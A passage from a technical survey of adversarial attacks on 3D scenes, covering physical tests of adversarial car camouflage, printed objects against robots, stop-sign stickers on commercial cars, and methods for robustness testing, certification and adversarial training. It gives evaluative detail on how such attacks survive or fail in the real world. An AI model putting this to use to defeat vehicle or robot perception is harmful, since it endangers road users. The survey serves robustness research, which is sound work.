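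Seyam and colleagues wanted gradients for attacks on this planner, but their video renderer needed about 1.4 hours on a graphics card for each scene, and one attack would take around 60 renderings. They replaced the cameras and the perception network with a small network that takes the true positions of nearby vehicles and passes them to the planner's original decision-making part. This makes the search practical, but it can change only how another vehicle moves, because paint and shape have no effect on a planner that receives positions directly. *Driving in Corner Case* (2025) also attacks through the behaviour of surrounding vehicles. UniAD and another model, VAD, completed more than 80% of their routes in normal traffic and did much worse among adversarial drivers.

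Simulators based on 3D Gaussian Splatting could bring appearance back into such tests. *DecoupleGS* (2026) presents an interactive simulator of this kind for testing end-to-end driving. The same splatted scene could render each new view for the car and supply the gradient for optimizing the paint. That gradient would omit the paint's effect on later views unless the simulator also differentiated through the planner's decisions and the car's motion.

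## From the renderer to the physical world

Most of the success rates so far come from rendered images. A manufactured object has to fool the victim model through a real lens, under real light and in the colours a printer can produce. Researchers have measured how much the success rate drops by rendering finished objects in a second renderer and by photographing printed ones. A few have also tested attacks on commercial products.

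### Where the losses come from

In simplified form, a camera records a point on an object as

recorded value = g(k · (ρ · E + s))

where ρ is the albedo, E is the light that reaches the point, s is the glossy reflection, k is the exposure and g is the camera's own processing. During the search, the renderer supplies its own version of each term. The attack may weaken wherever the real ones differ.

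Suppose a pattern places a dark patch of albedo 0.1 beside a pale one of 0.9. Under a light of 0.5, their brightnesses are 0.05 and 0.45, a ratio of nine to one. If the printer can only produce albedos of 0.15 and 0.8, the ratio falls to 5.3. If the finish is also glossy and both patches reflect another 0.1 of skylight, the brightnesses become 0.175 and 0.50, and the ratio falls below three. A shadow that the renderer left out can also darken half of the pattern.

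Cameras choose the exposure from the whole picture, so the same door looks lighter beside a dark hedge than beside a white wall. They also shift colours to cancel a lamp's tint. Compression and distance both remove fine detail. If a car 1.8 metres wide spans 100 pixels, each pixel averages 18 millimetres of paint, and a pattern of 5-millimetre squares turns into a uniform colour. A car crossing the view at 20 metres per second moves 20 centimetres during a 1/100-second exposure, which smears the pattern sideways.

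Errors in the reconstructed shape move the pattern. If the model of a car door is 2 centimetres too short, stripes that should continue onto the next panel no longer meet. Attacks that change an object's shape need much greater accuracy. Liu and colleagues let surface points move by at most 0.002 of the mesh's unit length. On an object 10 centimetres long, that is 0.2 millimetres, about the thickness of one layer from a common plastic 3D printer.

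### Tests in a second renderer

Rendering the finished object in another program is the easiest check because it requires no fabrication. Xiao and colleagues made adversarial meshes with Neural 3D Mesh Renderer, then rendered them in the ray tracer Mitsuba with the same camera and lights. Nearly every attack had produced the attacker's target label in the original renderer, but the targeted attacks rarely did in Mitsuba. About 60% of the Mitsuba renderings still received some wrong label, with rates from 32% to 83% depending on the classifier and the target class.

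Even the 60% may be too high, because any unaltered mesh that the classifiers fail to recognise in Mitsuba would also count towards it. The researchers kept only settings in which the classifiers recognised every unaltered mesh, but they checked this in the first renderer.

A shape attack works through small changes in shading, which two renderers can compute differently. Each of these shapes had also been optimised for one camera and one set of lights. In a further test, Xiao and colleagues estimated the camera and lighting from an image and varied both slightly during the search. A classifier then gave Mitsuba's rendering of an altered aeroplane the intended label, "hammerhead", and a reshaped rabbit hid a chair from a detector. These are single examples, but they suggest that allowing for uncertainty in the camera and lighting recovers some of the loss. The lighting estimate could not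 be exact because the simpler renderer applies one set of lights to the whole scene, while surfaces block and reflect light differently from place to place.

*Towards Transferable Targeted 3D Adversarial Attack in the Physical World* (2023) tested mainly changes in colour. Its method, TT3D, reconstructs an object as a NeRF and extracts a mesh. It then uses nvdiffrast to adjust the part of the network that stores colour, and to move the mesh corners slightly, to make a classifier give one chosen wrong label. The researchers then rendered the objects in MeshLab and Blender, which TT3D had not used. The table gives the percentage of renderings that received the chosen label, with averages calculated from the paper's results for each classifier.

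| Classifier used in the search | Classifier tested | nvdiffrast | MeshLab | Blender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | Same | 89.0 | 60.7 | 83.9 |
| ResNet-101 | Average of ten others | 65.4 | 48.7 | 47.9 |
| DenseNet-121 | Same | 96.7 | 74.7 | 88.8 |
| DenseNet-121 | Average of ten others | 51.1 | 39.2 | 35.3 |

The largest drop for any one classifier was from 89.1% to 51.2%, so the paper is wrong to report no significant loss of performance, though it is right that the attack still works in unfamiliar renderers. The loss also depends on the second renderer. Against the classifiers used in the search, the attack lost 22 to 28 percentage points in MeshLab and only 5 to 8 in Blender, so success in one renderer is weak evidence that an attack will work in another, or in front of a camera.

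TT3D kept far more of its targeted success than the shapes from *MeshAdv* did. It relied mostly on colour, and its search had already varied the viewpoint, distance, contrast and blur.

### Printed objects on a table

TT3D also tests 20 3D-printed objects, ten for each of the two classifiers used in the search. Each object was filmed against three backgrounds with a phone that circled it for about 20 seconds, and 200 frames were scored each time. The classifiers gave the chosen wrong label in 76% to 92% of frames, depending on the background. The averages were 83% for ResNet-101 and 82% for DenseNet-121, below the 89% and 97% in nvdiffrast.

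The missing comparison with unaltered prints matters less here than it would for an untargeted attack, because an ordinary printed object would rarely receive the target label. But the 12,000 frames are much weaker evidence than 12,000 independent trials would be, because neighbouring frames are almost identical and one unusual object among the ten can move a result by up to 10 percentage points. Athalye and colleagues' printed turtle is the same kind of evidence, from a single object.

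### Camouflage on a toy car

Lou and colleagues printed R-PGA and five rival patterns as stickers for a 1:24 model of an Audi Q5. They took about 1,200 photographs per pattern from all sides, at distances of 20 to 50 centimetres, with the camera angled down at 30 or 60 degrees. They tested the stickers only against YOLOv3, the detector they had used to optimise the patterns in the simulated comparison.

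The unpainted model scored 0.913 AP@0.5, compared with 0.525 for the ordinary car in simulation. Because these starting scores differ so much, comparing the fraction of the score that each pattern removed is more useful than comparing the final scores. Besides the attacks described earlier, the table includes GCAC, another 2025 method that corrects conflicts between the gradients from different views.

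| Attack | AP@0.5 on the toy car | Score removed in simulation | Score removed on the toy car |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTA | 0.833 | 34% | 9% |
| GRAC | 0.627 | 71% | 31% |
| GCAC | 0.562 | 77% | 38% |
| RAUCA-E2E | 0.345 | 79% | 62% |
| ACTIVE | 0.328 | 63% | 64% |
| R-PGA | 0.284 | 96% | 69% |

R-PGA came first and DTA last in both simulation and the physical tests, so simulation gave some indication of the ranking, but it predicted the size of the effect poorly. GRAC and GCAC lost at least half of their effect in the physical tests, while ACTIVE lost none and moved from fifth place to second. The fog and steeper camera angles in the simulated images may explain part of the difference.

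The reported lead of 6.12 points is also too large, because Lou and colleagues measured it against RAUCA-E2E. ACTIVE had a lower score, and the lead over it is 4.43 points. They didn't include PGA, their own earlier method and the closest rival on YOLOv3 in simulation, in the trial. If each pattern went onto the model only once, a badly aligned sticker would affect all of that pattern's photographs, and a gap of 4 points could come from the sticker as easily as from the method. DTA's weak result, like FCA's in simulation, suggests that unusual colours alone don't hide a car.

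The photographs also test the claim that a relightable model makes paint robust to changes in light. R-PGA was the strongest attack at all three light levels, but its score rose by 0.18 between normal and low light, from 0.185 to 0.364. The score for ACTIVE, which has no relightable model, rose by 0.15. GCAC's rose from 0.235 to 0.815, so some patterns that work in normal light almost stop working in low light.

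A test on a toy car omits most of the conditions that make an attack difficult in traffic. At full scale, 20 to 50 centimetres corresponds to 4.8 to 12 metres, and a driver at 50 kilometres per hour covers 12 metres in less than a second. The trial therefore provides little evidence about paint seen from 50 metres, where a car 1.8 metres wide might be only 36 pixels across. At the equivalent of 12 metres, a camera looking down at 30 degrees would be about 6 metres above the car, like a camera on a lamp post, whereas another car's camera looks almost horizontally. The model also stood still, without rain or dirt, and a printer could cover it far more precisely than anyone could wrap several square metres of curved bodywork.

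### Printed objects in front of real robots

Lee and colleagues tested their attack on a Fetch robot with a camera on its wrist. The policy had to reach a soup can in one environment and a cube-shaped object in another, while a printed adversarial cube or cylinder stood nearby. They ran 30 trials of each combination, covering five starting gripper positions and six object placements. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the gripper reached the adversarial object and, after the slash, the percentage in which it failed to reach its proper target.

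| Target and adversarial object | Simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Soup can, cube | 71.6 / 80.6 | 60.0 / 73.3 |
| Soup can, cylinder | 76.2 / 84.6 | 73.3 / 76.7 |
| Cube-shaped object, cube | 72.8 / 83.0 | 50.0 / 60.0 |
| Cube-shaped object, cylinder | 75.4 / 85.4 | 53.3 / 63.3 |

On average, both rates fell by about 15 percentage points. Lee and colleagues attributed the drop to lighting, shadows and print quality, but their experiment did not isolate the effect of each. The drop seems to have been larger in the second environment than in the first. The gripper reached the adversarial object in 40 of 60 trials in one environment and 31 of 60 in the other, a difference that could be due to chance.

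In total, the gripper went to the wrong object in 71 of 120 trials. The table includes no trials with an ordinary cube or cylinder in the same place, so it doesn't show how often the real policy makes that mistake when the object isn't adversarial. With an ordinary object, a policy that had learned to find its target would probably make the mistake less often.

Light that stayed brighter or dimmer throughout had little further effect. When light projected from a monitor changed during the movement, the rate of reaching the adversarial object fell to 37% in the first environment and 33% in the second. The paper nevertheless describes the attack as consistently effective under changing light. Hiding 40% to 70% of the object reduced the rates to 43% and 37%.

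*Tex3D* used a Franka arm with a single colour camera and ran 100 trials of each task with 3D-printed objects. When the objects' positions varied, the robot failed in 66.8% to 67.6% of trials, compared with 81% to 88% under similar variations in simulation. With flat patches, it failed in 41% to 51% of trials, or 50% to 57% when the search had averaged over transformations. This is good evidence that a texture wrapped around an object survives changes of position better than a flat patch does. To find how many failures the texture caused, we would need to subtract the robot's failures with ordinary printed objects, and real robots fail more often than simulated ones.

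### Commercial cars

In all of these trials, the researchers knew a great deal about the victim model, but the makers of commercial systems keep theirs secret. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested commercial systems in four cars from model years 2023 and 2024, all from popular brands in the United States. The attacks were flat stickers on stop signs and 25 mph signs, so the study is indirect evidence about 3D scenes.

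Wang and colleagues reproduced three published attacks that had transferred in the physical world from one research model to another. They optimised each attack on YOLOv5 and on Faster R-CNN, then drove the cars past the signs at 5 mph. Two of the cars could recognise stop signs and three could recognise speed limits, which made 30 combinations of attack, research model, car and sign. They tested each combination three times. The cars recognised the unaltered signs every time. Two combinations, both involving the stop sign and the same car, hid the sign in all three runs, and the other 28 never succeeded. The success rate was therefore 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer in the original papers.

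Three runs are weak evidence about any single combination, because an attack that works 63% of the time would still fail all three about 5% of the time. The pattern across 28 combinations is much stronger evidence that success on research models overstates the danger to products. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results cover at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023, but the estimate assumes that one car model represents every model its brand sells.

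Wang and colleagues also found that three of the four cars remembered signs. These cars still reacted to a sign that had been shown for one to three seconds and then hidden for up to a minute before they drove past the spot. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack must succeed at every moment when the car could detect the sign, whereas a fake sign has to work only once. An attack that succeeds in half of the frames may therefore almost always fail to hide a real sign but almost always succeed in faking one. When the researchers rescored earlier hiding attacks to account for this memory, some reported success rates of about 50% to 90% fell to 6.6% or less, even for attackers with full access to the model.

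But memory can't explain every failed attack. All six attacks failed on the fourth car, which did not remember stop signs, while the one car that an attack fooled did remember them. Differences between the research models and the cars' own models must account for some of the results. The slow speed also made the sign easier to detect. A car takes 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph but less than 4 at 30 mph, so it has fewer chances to detect the sign at the higher speed.

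An earlier paper, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), reported that printed signs consistently fooled a commercial car in real driving. This is compatible with the results of Wang and colleagues, who also found one car that two attacks fooled every time. A successful attack on one product shows a real weakness in that product but is little evidence about others.

Vehicle camouflage faces similar obstacles. Driving software can't remember a fixed location for a moving car, but it can track the car from frame to frame, typically for up to three seconds after the last detection. If paint hides a car in 70% of frames and the misses are independent, the chance of ten misses in a row is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. The true chance is higher because real misses cluster: a view that hides the car in one frame probably hides it in the next. Average precision on separate photographs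 doesn't measure this clustering. A system with LiDAR or radar may also still detect the car.

### Better renderers or small trials?

Better renderers may be closing the gap between simulation and the physical world, but these results don't establish it. R-PGA has the most detailed model of light in the toy-car trial and the lowest score, and the robot attacks kept most of their simulated effect. However, R-PGA also differs from its rivals in how it selects viewpoints and weather. Lou and colleagues tested the contribution of each part only in the CARLA simulator, so we can't tell whether the renderer explains R-PGA's lead in the toy-car trial. ACTIVE, from 2023, kept all of its simulated effect on the toy car, while R-PGA lost more than a quarter of its effect.

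The other reading, that the trials are too small to tell, is better supported for vehicles. The toy-car trial used one model car at short range and a detector that the attackers knew completely, and the differences between the best patterns were small. But the tabletop trials do show that manufactured objects can fool a known model at close range. In those trials, classifiers repeatedly gave labels that researchers had chosen in advance, and a gripper went to the wrong object in more than half of its attempts.

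Finding out whether better rendering is the reason would require a more controlled trial. Researchers would optimise one pattern with a simple renderer and another with a detailed one, keep the rest of the search identical, and test both on full-size cars alongside a plain wrap and a random pattern. They would also have to measure whether the driving software loses track of the car, since it can keep tracking a car that the detector misses in many separate frames.

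## Adversarial scenes in robustness testing and training

A tester can use the same search as an attacker to find out where a model fails, and a developer can add the failures to the training data. Both need a definition of how the model should behave when a scene changes. Jain and colleagues call the desired property semantic robustness: a small change in the scene parameters should cause at most a small change in the output. For a classifier, the label should stay the same:

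f(r(Φ′)) = f(r(Φ)) for every Φ′ with ‖Φ′ − Φ‖ ≤ ε

A semantic counterexample is a scene Φ′ that lies within the limit ε but gets a different label. The search is for the counterexample closest to the starting scene.

This definition compares the model's outputs with each other, not with the truth, so a classifier that labels every image "bus" has no counterexamples. If a classifier mislabels the starting scene and gets a nearby scene right, the nearby scene counts as a counterexample. A tester should start from scenes that the model labels correctly and also report its accuracy. A detector's output should sometimes change, because the box should move when the car does. Jain and colleagues kept their changes to the scene small enough that the original boxes could still serve as the correct answers.

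### Existence, size and frequency

A test can answer three questions about a model's failures. Let F(Φ) be 1 if the model fails on scene Φ and 0 otherwise.

- Does a failure exist? A single scene with F(Φ) = 1 settles this.
- How large is the failing region? This is the share of the allowed range A in which the model fails, ∫_A F(Φ) dΦ / ∫_A dΦ.
- How often will the model fail in use? This is ∫ F(Φ) · p(Φ) dΦ, where p(Φ) describes how often each scene occurs.

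Suppose a detector misses a van only when the camera is within 5 degrees of straight behind it. The failing region covers 10 of 360 degrees, or 2.8%. A robot that circles parked vans would miss them about that often, but a car following the van would miss it almost all the time. Testing on random poses can also overstate how often a model fails in use. Alcorn and colleagues' classifier failed on 97% of random poses, but most of those poses show vehicles tilted or overturned in ways that a driver rarely sees.

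The size of a region also depends on how the tester measures the parameters. If a detector works from 10 to 40 metres and fails from 40 to 50, it fails in 25% of the distance range. But a car's width in the image is proportional to 1/distance, which falls from 0.1 to 0.02 over those distances. On that scale, the detector fails from 0.025 to 0.02, which is only 6% of the range.

To estimate frequency, a tester can draw scenes at random from p(Φ). If N scenes produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/N with 95% confidence. Showing that it is below 1% takes 300 scenes, and showing that it is below one in a million takes 3 million. The tester can find rare failures sooner by drawing scenes from another distribution q(Φ) that favours difficult ones, then correcting the count:

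failure rate ≈ (1/N) Σ F(Φ_i) · p(Φ_i)/q(Φ_i)

If q produces a low sun ten times as often as p does, each failure in low sun counts as a tenth of a failure. An adversarial search can help choose q, as long as q gives every scene in which the model might fail a nonzero probability. The accuracy of the estimated failure rate also depends on how accurately p is estimated.

### Why a failed attack proves nothing

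A search that finds no adversarial scene may have started in the wrong place, taken steps of the wrong size or varied too few parameters. When Jain and colleagues attacked the detector SqueezeDet, it seemed robust as long as they changed only one parameter at a time: the vehicles' colour, position, rotation or mesh, the weather, or the foliage. Its mean average precision stayed between 98.2 and 99.7, compared with 99.4 on unaltered scenes. Changing position and rotation together reduced it to 82.0, and changing the mesh as well reduced it to 65.9.

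Attacking a model directly can also miss failures that an attack on another model finds. Jain and colleagues ran a Carlini–Wagner attack on VGG-16 and tested ResNet-50 on the resulting images. Its accuracy was 58.8%. When they ran the same kind of attack on ResNet-50 itself, with a larger step size, its accuracy was higher, at 69.7%.

They also reported that changing the light did not affect VGG-16's accuracy, so they omitted light from their results. Zeng and colleagues and Liu and colleagues had both found adversarial lighting for other classifiers. VGG-16 may have been more robust to light, or the search may have been too weak to find its failures.

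### Ruling out rendering artefacts

A successful search shows only that the model fails on a rendered image. The cause might be a coloured blob in a reconstruction or a shadow that the renderer left out. Four controls help find the cause.

The simplest control is a clean re-render, which passes the unaltered scene through the same renderer. If the model fails on this image, the renderer may be at fault. Liu and colleagues rendered 75 detailed 3D objects from 16 directions against plain and photographic backgrounds, and kept only the combinations that ResNet-101 labelled correctly, so every attack began from a recognisable image. Because they discarded the other combinations, their control doesn't show how often rendering alone caused a mistake. A clean re-render also can't detect an artefact that appears only after the attack, such as visible facets on a stretched mesh.

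Comparing adversarial changes with random changes of equal size shows whether the optimisation matters. Within the limits that Liu and colleagues set on lighting and shape, adversarial changes fooled the classifier more often than random ones. Equal rates would have meant that the classifier was sensitive to any unusual lighting or shape. UniTexture's random-texture control showed that noise alone caused a substantial share of OpenVLA's failures.

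Rendering the finished scene in a second program can expose errors specific to the first. Tests of MeshAdv and TT3D showed that an attack may lose much of its effect in the second renderer. But two renderers can share an error. For example, if both use a reconstructed mesh of a car that lacks door mirrors, both will render the car without them.

Photographing a printed object avoids errors in the renderer and the reconstruction, but manufacturing the object introduces others. If the printed object doesn't fool the model, the original failure may have been an artefact of the rendering or reconstruction, or the printer may have reproduced the colours badly. Photographing an ordinary printed object in the same positions shows how often the model fails without the attack.

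Comparing the controls shows how much each factor contributes. Suppose a detector is tested on 100 images of each kind and finds the car in 95 photographs, 90 clean re-renders, 75 renderings with random paint and 20 with optimised paint. The renderer accounts for 5 of the missed cars, unusual paint for 15 and optimisation for 55. If the detector finds 40 of the optimised cars in a second renderer and its other results stay the same, 20 of the 55 failures caused by optimisation depended on the first renderer.

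For scenes made with 3D Gaussian Splatting, a program can also estimate where the rendering is likely to be wrong. *PRIMU* (2025) attaches information about past rendering errors and camera coverage to each ellipsoid. It renders this information from a new viewpoint, and a statistical model turns the result into a map of the expected error at each pixel. *QuantileGS* (2026) instead puts statistical bounds on the colour errors. A tester could use either method to reject adversarial viewpoints in which the tested model's mistake depends on unreliable pixels.

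### Mapping failures over controlled parameters

Once a search has found a failure, a tester needs to know how far it extends and which parameters cause it. *3DB* (Leclerc, Salman and colleagues, 2021) presented a framework for this kind of debugging that uses photorealistic simulation, so a tester can change one property of a scene while keeping the others fixed. The framework combines many earlier robustness tests and lets users study how different factors interact.

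Suppose a tester renders a mug from 36 directions, at 5 distances and against 4 backgrounds, which gives 720 images. If the classifier fails on 72 of them, its overall failure rate is 10%. But if all 72 have the same background, the classifier fails on 40% of the 180 images with that background and on none of the others. The tester can then investigate the background instead of collecting more pictures of mugs from unusual angles.

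This approach needs no gradients and works with any classifier that returns a label. Its main limitation is the number of combinations. Testing ten values for each of six parameters requires a million renderings, and can still miss a failure that occurs only in a narrow range between those values. A tester can get around this by using an adversarial search to find a failure, then a fine grid to map the scenes around it.

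### Smoothing over camera movement

Certification tries to prove that a model's output stays acceptable for every scene in a range. One approach, randomised smoothing, replaces the model with a version that takes a vote over many noisy copies of the input. According to *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025), the original method adds random noise to the pixels. Camera-motion smoothing adds it to the camera's pose v instead:

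g(v) = the label c with the highest probability P(f(r(v + e)) = c)

where e is normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. If the winning label has a probability of at least p, which must be more than one half, it can't change for any camera movement shorter than

R = σ · z(p)

where z(p) is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p.

For example, suppose the camera can move only along a line, σ is 10 centimetres and the classifier outputs "mug" at 90% of the noisy positions. In the worst case, all the failures lie on one side, starting 12.8 centimetres from the camera, because 10% of the noise falls beyond that point. If the camera moves 12 centimetres towards them, slightly more than half of the noisy positions still produce "mug", so the vote doesn't change. The guaranteed distance is therefore 12.8 centimetres. More noise can shorten it, for example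 to 10.5 centimetres if σ is 20 centimetres and the share falls to 70%.

Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, extended smoothing from pixels to parameters such as an image's angle of rotation. They had to deal with rounding and interpolation errors, because rotating a digital image by 10 degrees and then by 20 gives slightly different pixels from rotating it once by 30. They developed three defences with guarantees of different strength, depending on how each one bounds this error. A renderer avoids this problem because it can draw the scene directly from the final camera position.

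The guarantee applies to the smoothed model, not the original. It holds only with high probability, because the program estimates p from a limited number of samples. Each answer also requires many renderings from nearby positions. A robot in an unfamiliar room has only its current image, so it would first need a 3D model of the room to produce these renderings.

### Bounds on every pixel

Another approach calculates the lowest and highest value that each pixel can take, then passes these bounds through the network. The model from the lamp example outputs "car" if the score 10(b − 0.5) is positive, where b is now the brightness of one pixel. If b stays between 0.6 and 0.7 for every camera pose in the range, the score stays between 1 and 2, which proves that the model is right for every pose. If the program can establish only that b lies between 0.45 and 0.85, the lower bound on the score is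 −0.5, so the program can't prove that the model is right for every pose, even if it is.

So far, the certified ranges have often been tiny. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) included a benchmark called MetaRoom, in which small networks classify 32-by-56-pixel images of indoor objects into 20 classes. Its camera ranges include 0.00001 metres (a hundredth of a millimetre) and 0.00025 degrees, which shifts the view of an object 10 metres away by about 0.04 millimetres. Covering a movement of 1 metre in one direction with intervals 0.00002 metres wide would take 50,000 separate proofs.

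*Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods* (2024) also notes that existing methods for camera motion cover a very limited range. It instead certifies all weighted mixtures of a set of example images. This works well for changes in brightness, because a mixture of a bright and a dark photograph resembles one taken in medium light. It would work poorly for large movements, because mixing two photographs of a car in different places produces a double exposure.

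*Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) bounds pixel values under 3D camera motion in flat scenes. A flat scene makes the calculation easier because a formula called a homography gives the new position of every point when the camera moves. The method finds a limit on how fast a pixel's value can change as the camera moves. If a pixel has the value 0.6 at one pose and can't change by more than 0.05 per centimetre, it must stay between 0.55 and 0.65 within 1 centimetre of that pose. The paper applies the method to a classifier that recognises runways and finds practical weaknesses to camera motion.

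### Certified rendering of splatted scenes

Most real scenes aren't flat. *Abstract Rendering* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) presents AbstractSplat, a program that bounds the value of every pixel of a 3DGS scene over a continuous range of camera poses. The program encloses each smooth function between straight lines for most rendering steps, but two steps need special treatment.

The front-to-back order of the ellipsoids can change when the camera moves. Take two ellipsoids with opacity 0.8 and brightnesses of 0.9 and 0.1, in front of a black background. The pixel's value is 0.736 if the bright one is in front and 0.224 if the dark one is. A naive method lets either ellipsoid fill either place in the order, or even both at once, which gives bounds of 0.096 and 0.864. AbstractSplat instead considers separately whether each ellipsoid hides each of the others, which narrows the bounds here to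 0.16 and 0.80.

The other difficult step is inverting the matrix that describes each spot's shape in the image. If the spot is long and thin, a tiny uncertainty in the matrix becomes a large one in its inverse. In one of the paper's examples, an entry in the matrix varies by about 1%, but the corresponding entry in the inverse varies by 37%. Li and colleagues got tighter bounds by refitting the scene with a penalty on thin ellipsoids.

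They measured precision by the average gap between the upper and lower bounds, combining the three colour channels. A gap of zero means the bounds determine the pixel's colour exactly, and the maximum gap, √3 (about 1.73), means the pixel could have any colour. The last column shows the gap they observed by rendering randomly sampled poses. Distances are in scene units, and 0.1 units in the bulldozer scene is 10 centimetres.

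| Scene | Range of camera movement | Image size | Time | Average gap, proved | Average gap, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lego bulldozer | 0.1 units in each direction | 80 × 80 | 45 min | 0.85 | 0.31 |
| Lego bulldozer | 0.3 radians (17°) about one axis | 80 × 80 | 138 min | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Pine trees | 10 units along one axis | 72 × 72 | 82 min | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Airport | 0.001 radians (0.06°) about one axis | 160 × 160 | 20 min | 0.40 | 0.02 |
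| Garden | 0.05 units along one axis | 100 × 100 | 5 min | 1.10 | 0.08 |
| Tree stump | 0.002 units in each direction | 200 × 200 | 10 min | 0.12 | 0.01 |

These ranges are much larger than MetaRoom's, but the bounds are loose. For the bulldozer, the average gap of 0.85 is about half of the maximum, and at least one pixel could have any colour. Even the tree stump's gap of 0.12 corresponds to about ±0.035 in each channel, five times the change that Goodfellow and colleagues used to fool GoogLeNet. The bounds also treat pixels independently, so they include many images that no camera could take. The proof may therefore fail even if the network is correct for every real pose.

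Dividing the range into smaller parts tightens the bounds. For the pine trees, using 200 parts instead of 100 reduced the average gap from 0.47 to 0.41 but increased the time from 48 to 82 minutes. Li and colleagues found that the time grows in proportion to the number of pixels. At that rate, the 45-minute bulldozer calculation would take about ten days for an image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels.

AbstractSplat can also bound the effect of changes to the scene itself. Li and colleagues kept the camera still and let the red channel of two trees vary by up to 0.5. In separate tests, they moved the trees by up to 1 metre and varied their opacity. The same approach could cover every colour an attacker might paint on an object.

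In a second paper with the same main title, Ji, Li and colleagues (2025) propagated the pixel bounds through neural networks. According to their conference slides, they aim to identify the regions of camera poses and scenes where a network is reliably correct and where it is not. Such a proof covers the reconstructed scene, so it provides little evidence about the real place if the reconstruction contains errors.

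*Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026) takes a statistical approach to testing robots. Its tests move the camera within a six-dimensional box of three angles and three distances, and record the largest change in any of the robot's commands except those for the gripper. Conformal prediction then turns these results into a bound. For example, after 99 random trials, a new trial from the same distribution has at least a 95% chance of giving a result at or below the 95th smallest. The bound describes how often large changes occur, but it doesn't rule out a large change at a rare pose chosen by an attacker.

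### Training on rendered oranges

Adversarial training trains a model on scenes it gets wrong and keeps updating those scenes as the model improves. Liu and colleagues tested whether adversarial training on rendered images helps a classifier recognize real photographs. They used CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photographs in 100 classes, including oranges. They added 100 rendered images of oranges under either random or adversarial lighting, which made up roughly 0.2% of the training set.

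Liu and colleagues' program changed the lighting on every pass through the training data. In the adversarial version, it adjusted the lighting along the gradient until the classifier made a mistake or 30 steps had passed. Small changes were enough early in training, but later the changes had to be large, and the search sometimes failed. Liu and colleagues then photographed real oranges in a laboratory while a projector cast patterns of light on them. They averaged the results over five trained classifiers.

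| Training images | Accuracy on 500 photographs of oranges |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 only | 4.6% |
| CIFAR-100 and 100 oranges in random light | 40.4% |
| CIFAR-100 and 100 oranges in adversarial light | 65.8% |

All three versions scored about 77% on the ordinary CIFAR-100 test, so the extra images did not noticeably reduce accuracy on it. Adding oranges rendered in random light accounts for 35.8 points of the improvement, and choosing the light adversarially accounts for another 25.4.

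The adversarial lights seem to have been more effective than the random ones because of the direction of the lighting change more than its size. Random lighting altered each coefficient by up to 0.5, which gives a typical total change of √(27 × 0.5²/3) = 1.5 over the 27 coefficients that matter most for a matt surface. If each adversarial step had a length of 0.05, 30 steps could also move the light by at most 1.5.

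However, the experiment covers one class, one laboratory and one camera. Every test photograph shows an orange, so a classifier that called any round object in strange light an orange would also score well. The ordinary CIFAR-100 test can't rule this out because its photographs don't have projected light. Photographs of apples and other round objects under the same projector would show whether the classifier had learned to recognise oranges. Liu and colleagues described the experiment as preliminary.

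### Retraining on semantic counterexamples

Jain and colleagues tested 12 classes, using only renderings. They replaced half of the training images with counterexamples and trained each classifier for another 20 rounds. They then tested the retrained classifier on the old counterexamples, made by attacking the original classifier, and against new attacks on the retrained classifier itself. The second test is closer to facing an attacker who knows about the defence. The figures below are average accuracies over three kinds of attack, calculated from the paper's results.

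| Attack that made the training scenes | VGG-16, old scenes | VGG-16, new attacks | ResNet-50, old scenes | ResNet-50, new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original classifier) | 55.7% | 57.2% | 59.3% | – |
| Sign only | 93.3% | 82.9% | 94.2% | 51.0% |
| Projected gradient | 93.8% | 84.8% | 93.4% | 73.4% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 95.0% | 89.4% | 92.4% | 67.7% |

Retraining worked well for VGG-16. The retrained network kept most of its advantage against new attacks and lost less than 1 percentage point of accuracy on clean renderings. Training against one kind of attack also helped against the other two.

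The results for ResNet-50 are much weaker. Retraining lowered the score on clean renderings by at most 2 points and seemed to work on the old scenes, but new attacks removed much of the benefit. The version trained on sign-only attacks averaged 51.0%, below the original classifier's 59.3%. Under new projected gradient attacks, the three retrained versions scored between 33.1% and 58.6%, compared with 61.2% for the original. The paper's claim that retraining gives some robustness against all the tested attacks therefore doesn't hold for ResNet-50.

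These comparisons are approximate because the new attacks used only 232 test images, while the original ResNet-50's scores come from the full set of 3,670. The paper's figures for the original ResNet-50 under new attacks are identical to those for VGG-16, apparently by mistake.

Retraining the detector SqueezeDet on counterexamples involved a worse trade-off. Its mean average precision rose from 65.9 to 72.8 on altered scenes but fell from 99.4 to 84.7 on unaltered ones. Its recall on unaltered scenes, the share of real vehicles that it found, also fell from 100% to 93.7%. A developer would have to expect attacks very often to accept this trade-off.

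Jain and colleagues didn't retrain any classifier on randomly posed objects, so their results can't show that gradients produce better training data than sampling does. They calculated an "information worth" for each set of scenes, which measures how thoroughly the classifier mixes up the true classes, with less weight on images that look unlike the originals. For VGG-16, Halton sampling over a wide range of rotations scored highest, at 1.11, while the best gradient attack scored 0.96.

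### Training for unfamiliar viewpoints

Viewpoint-invariant adversarial training (VIAT), which Ruan, Dong and colleagues developed in 2023, extends the search for bad viewpoints to training. In simplified form, it solves

minimise over θ: Σ_i max over p_i of E_{v∼p_i}[L(f_θ(r_i(v)), y_i)]

where θ stands for the classifier's weights, r_i(v) is object i rendered from viewpoint v, y_i is its correct label and p_i is a distribution of viewpoints. The inner search moves each distribution towards viewpoints that the classifier gets wrong, and the outer one trains the classifier on images from those viewpoints.

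The mixture of normal distributions that Ruan and Dong's group used in the search also helps in training. A classifier trained only on views of a car's underside, for example, could improve on those views but remain weak on views of the rear.

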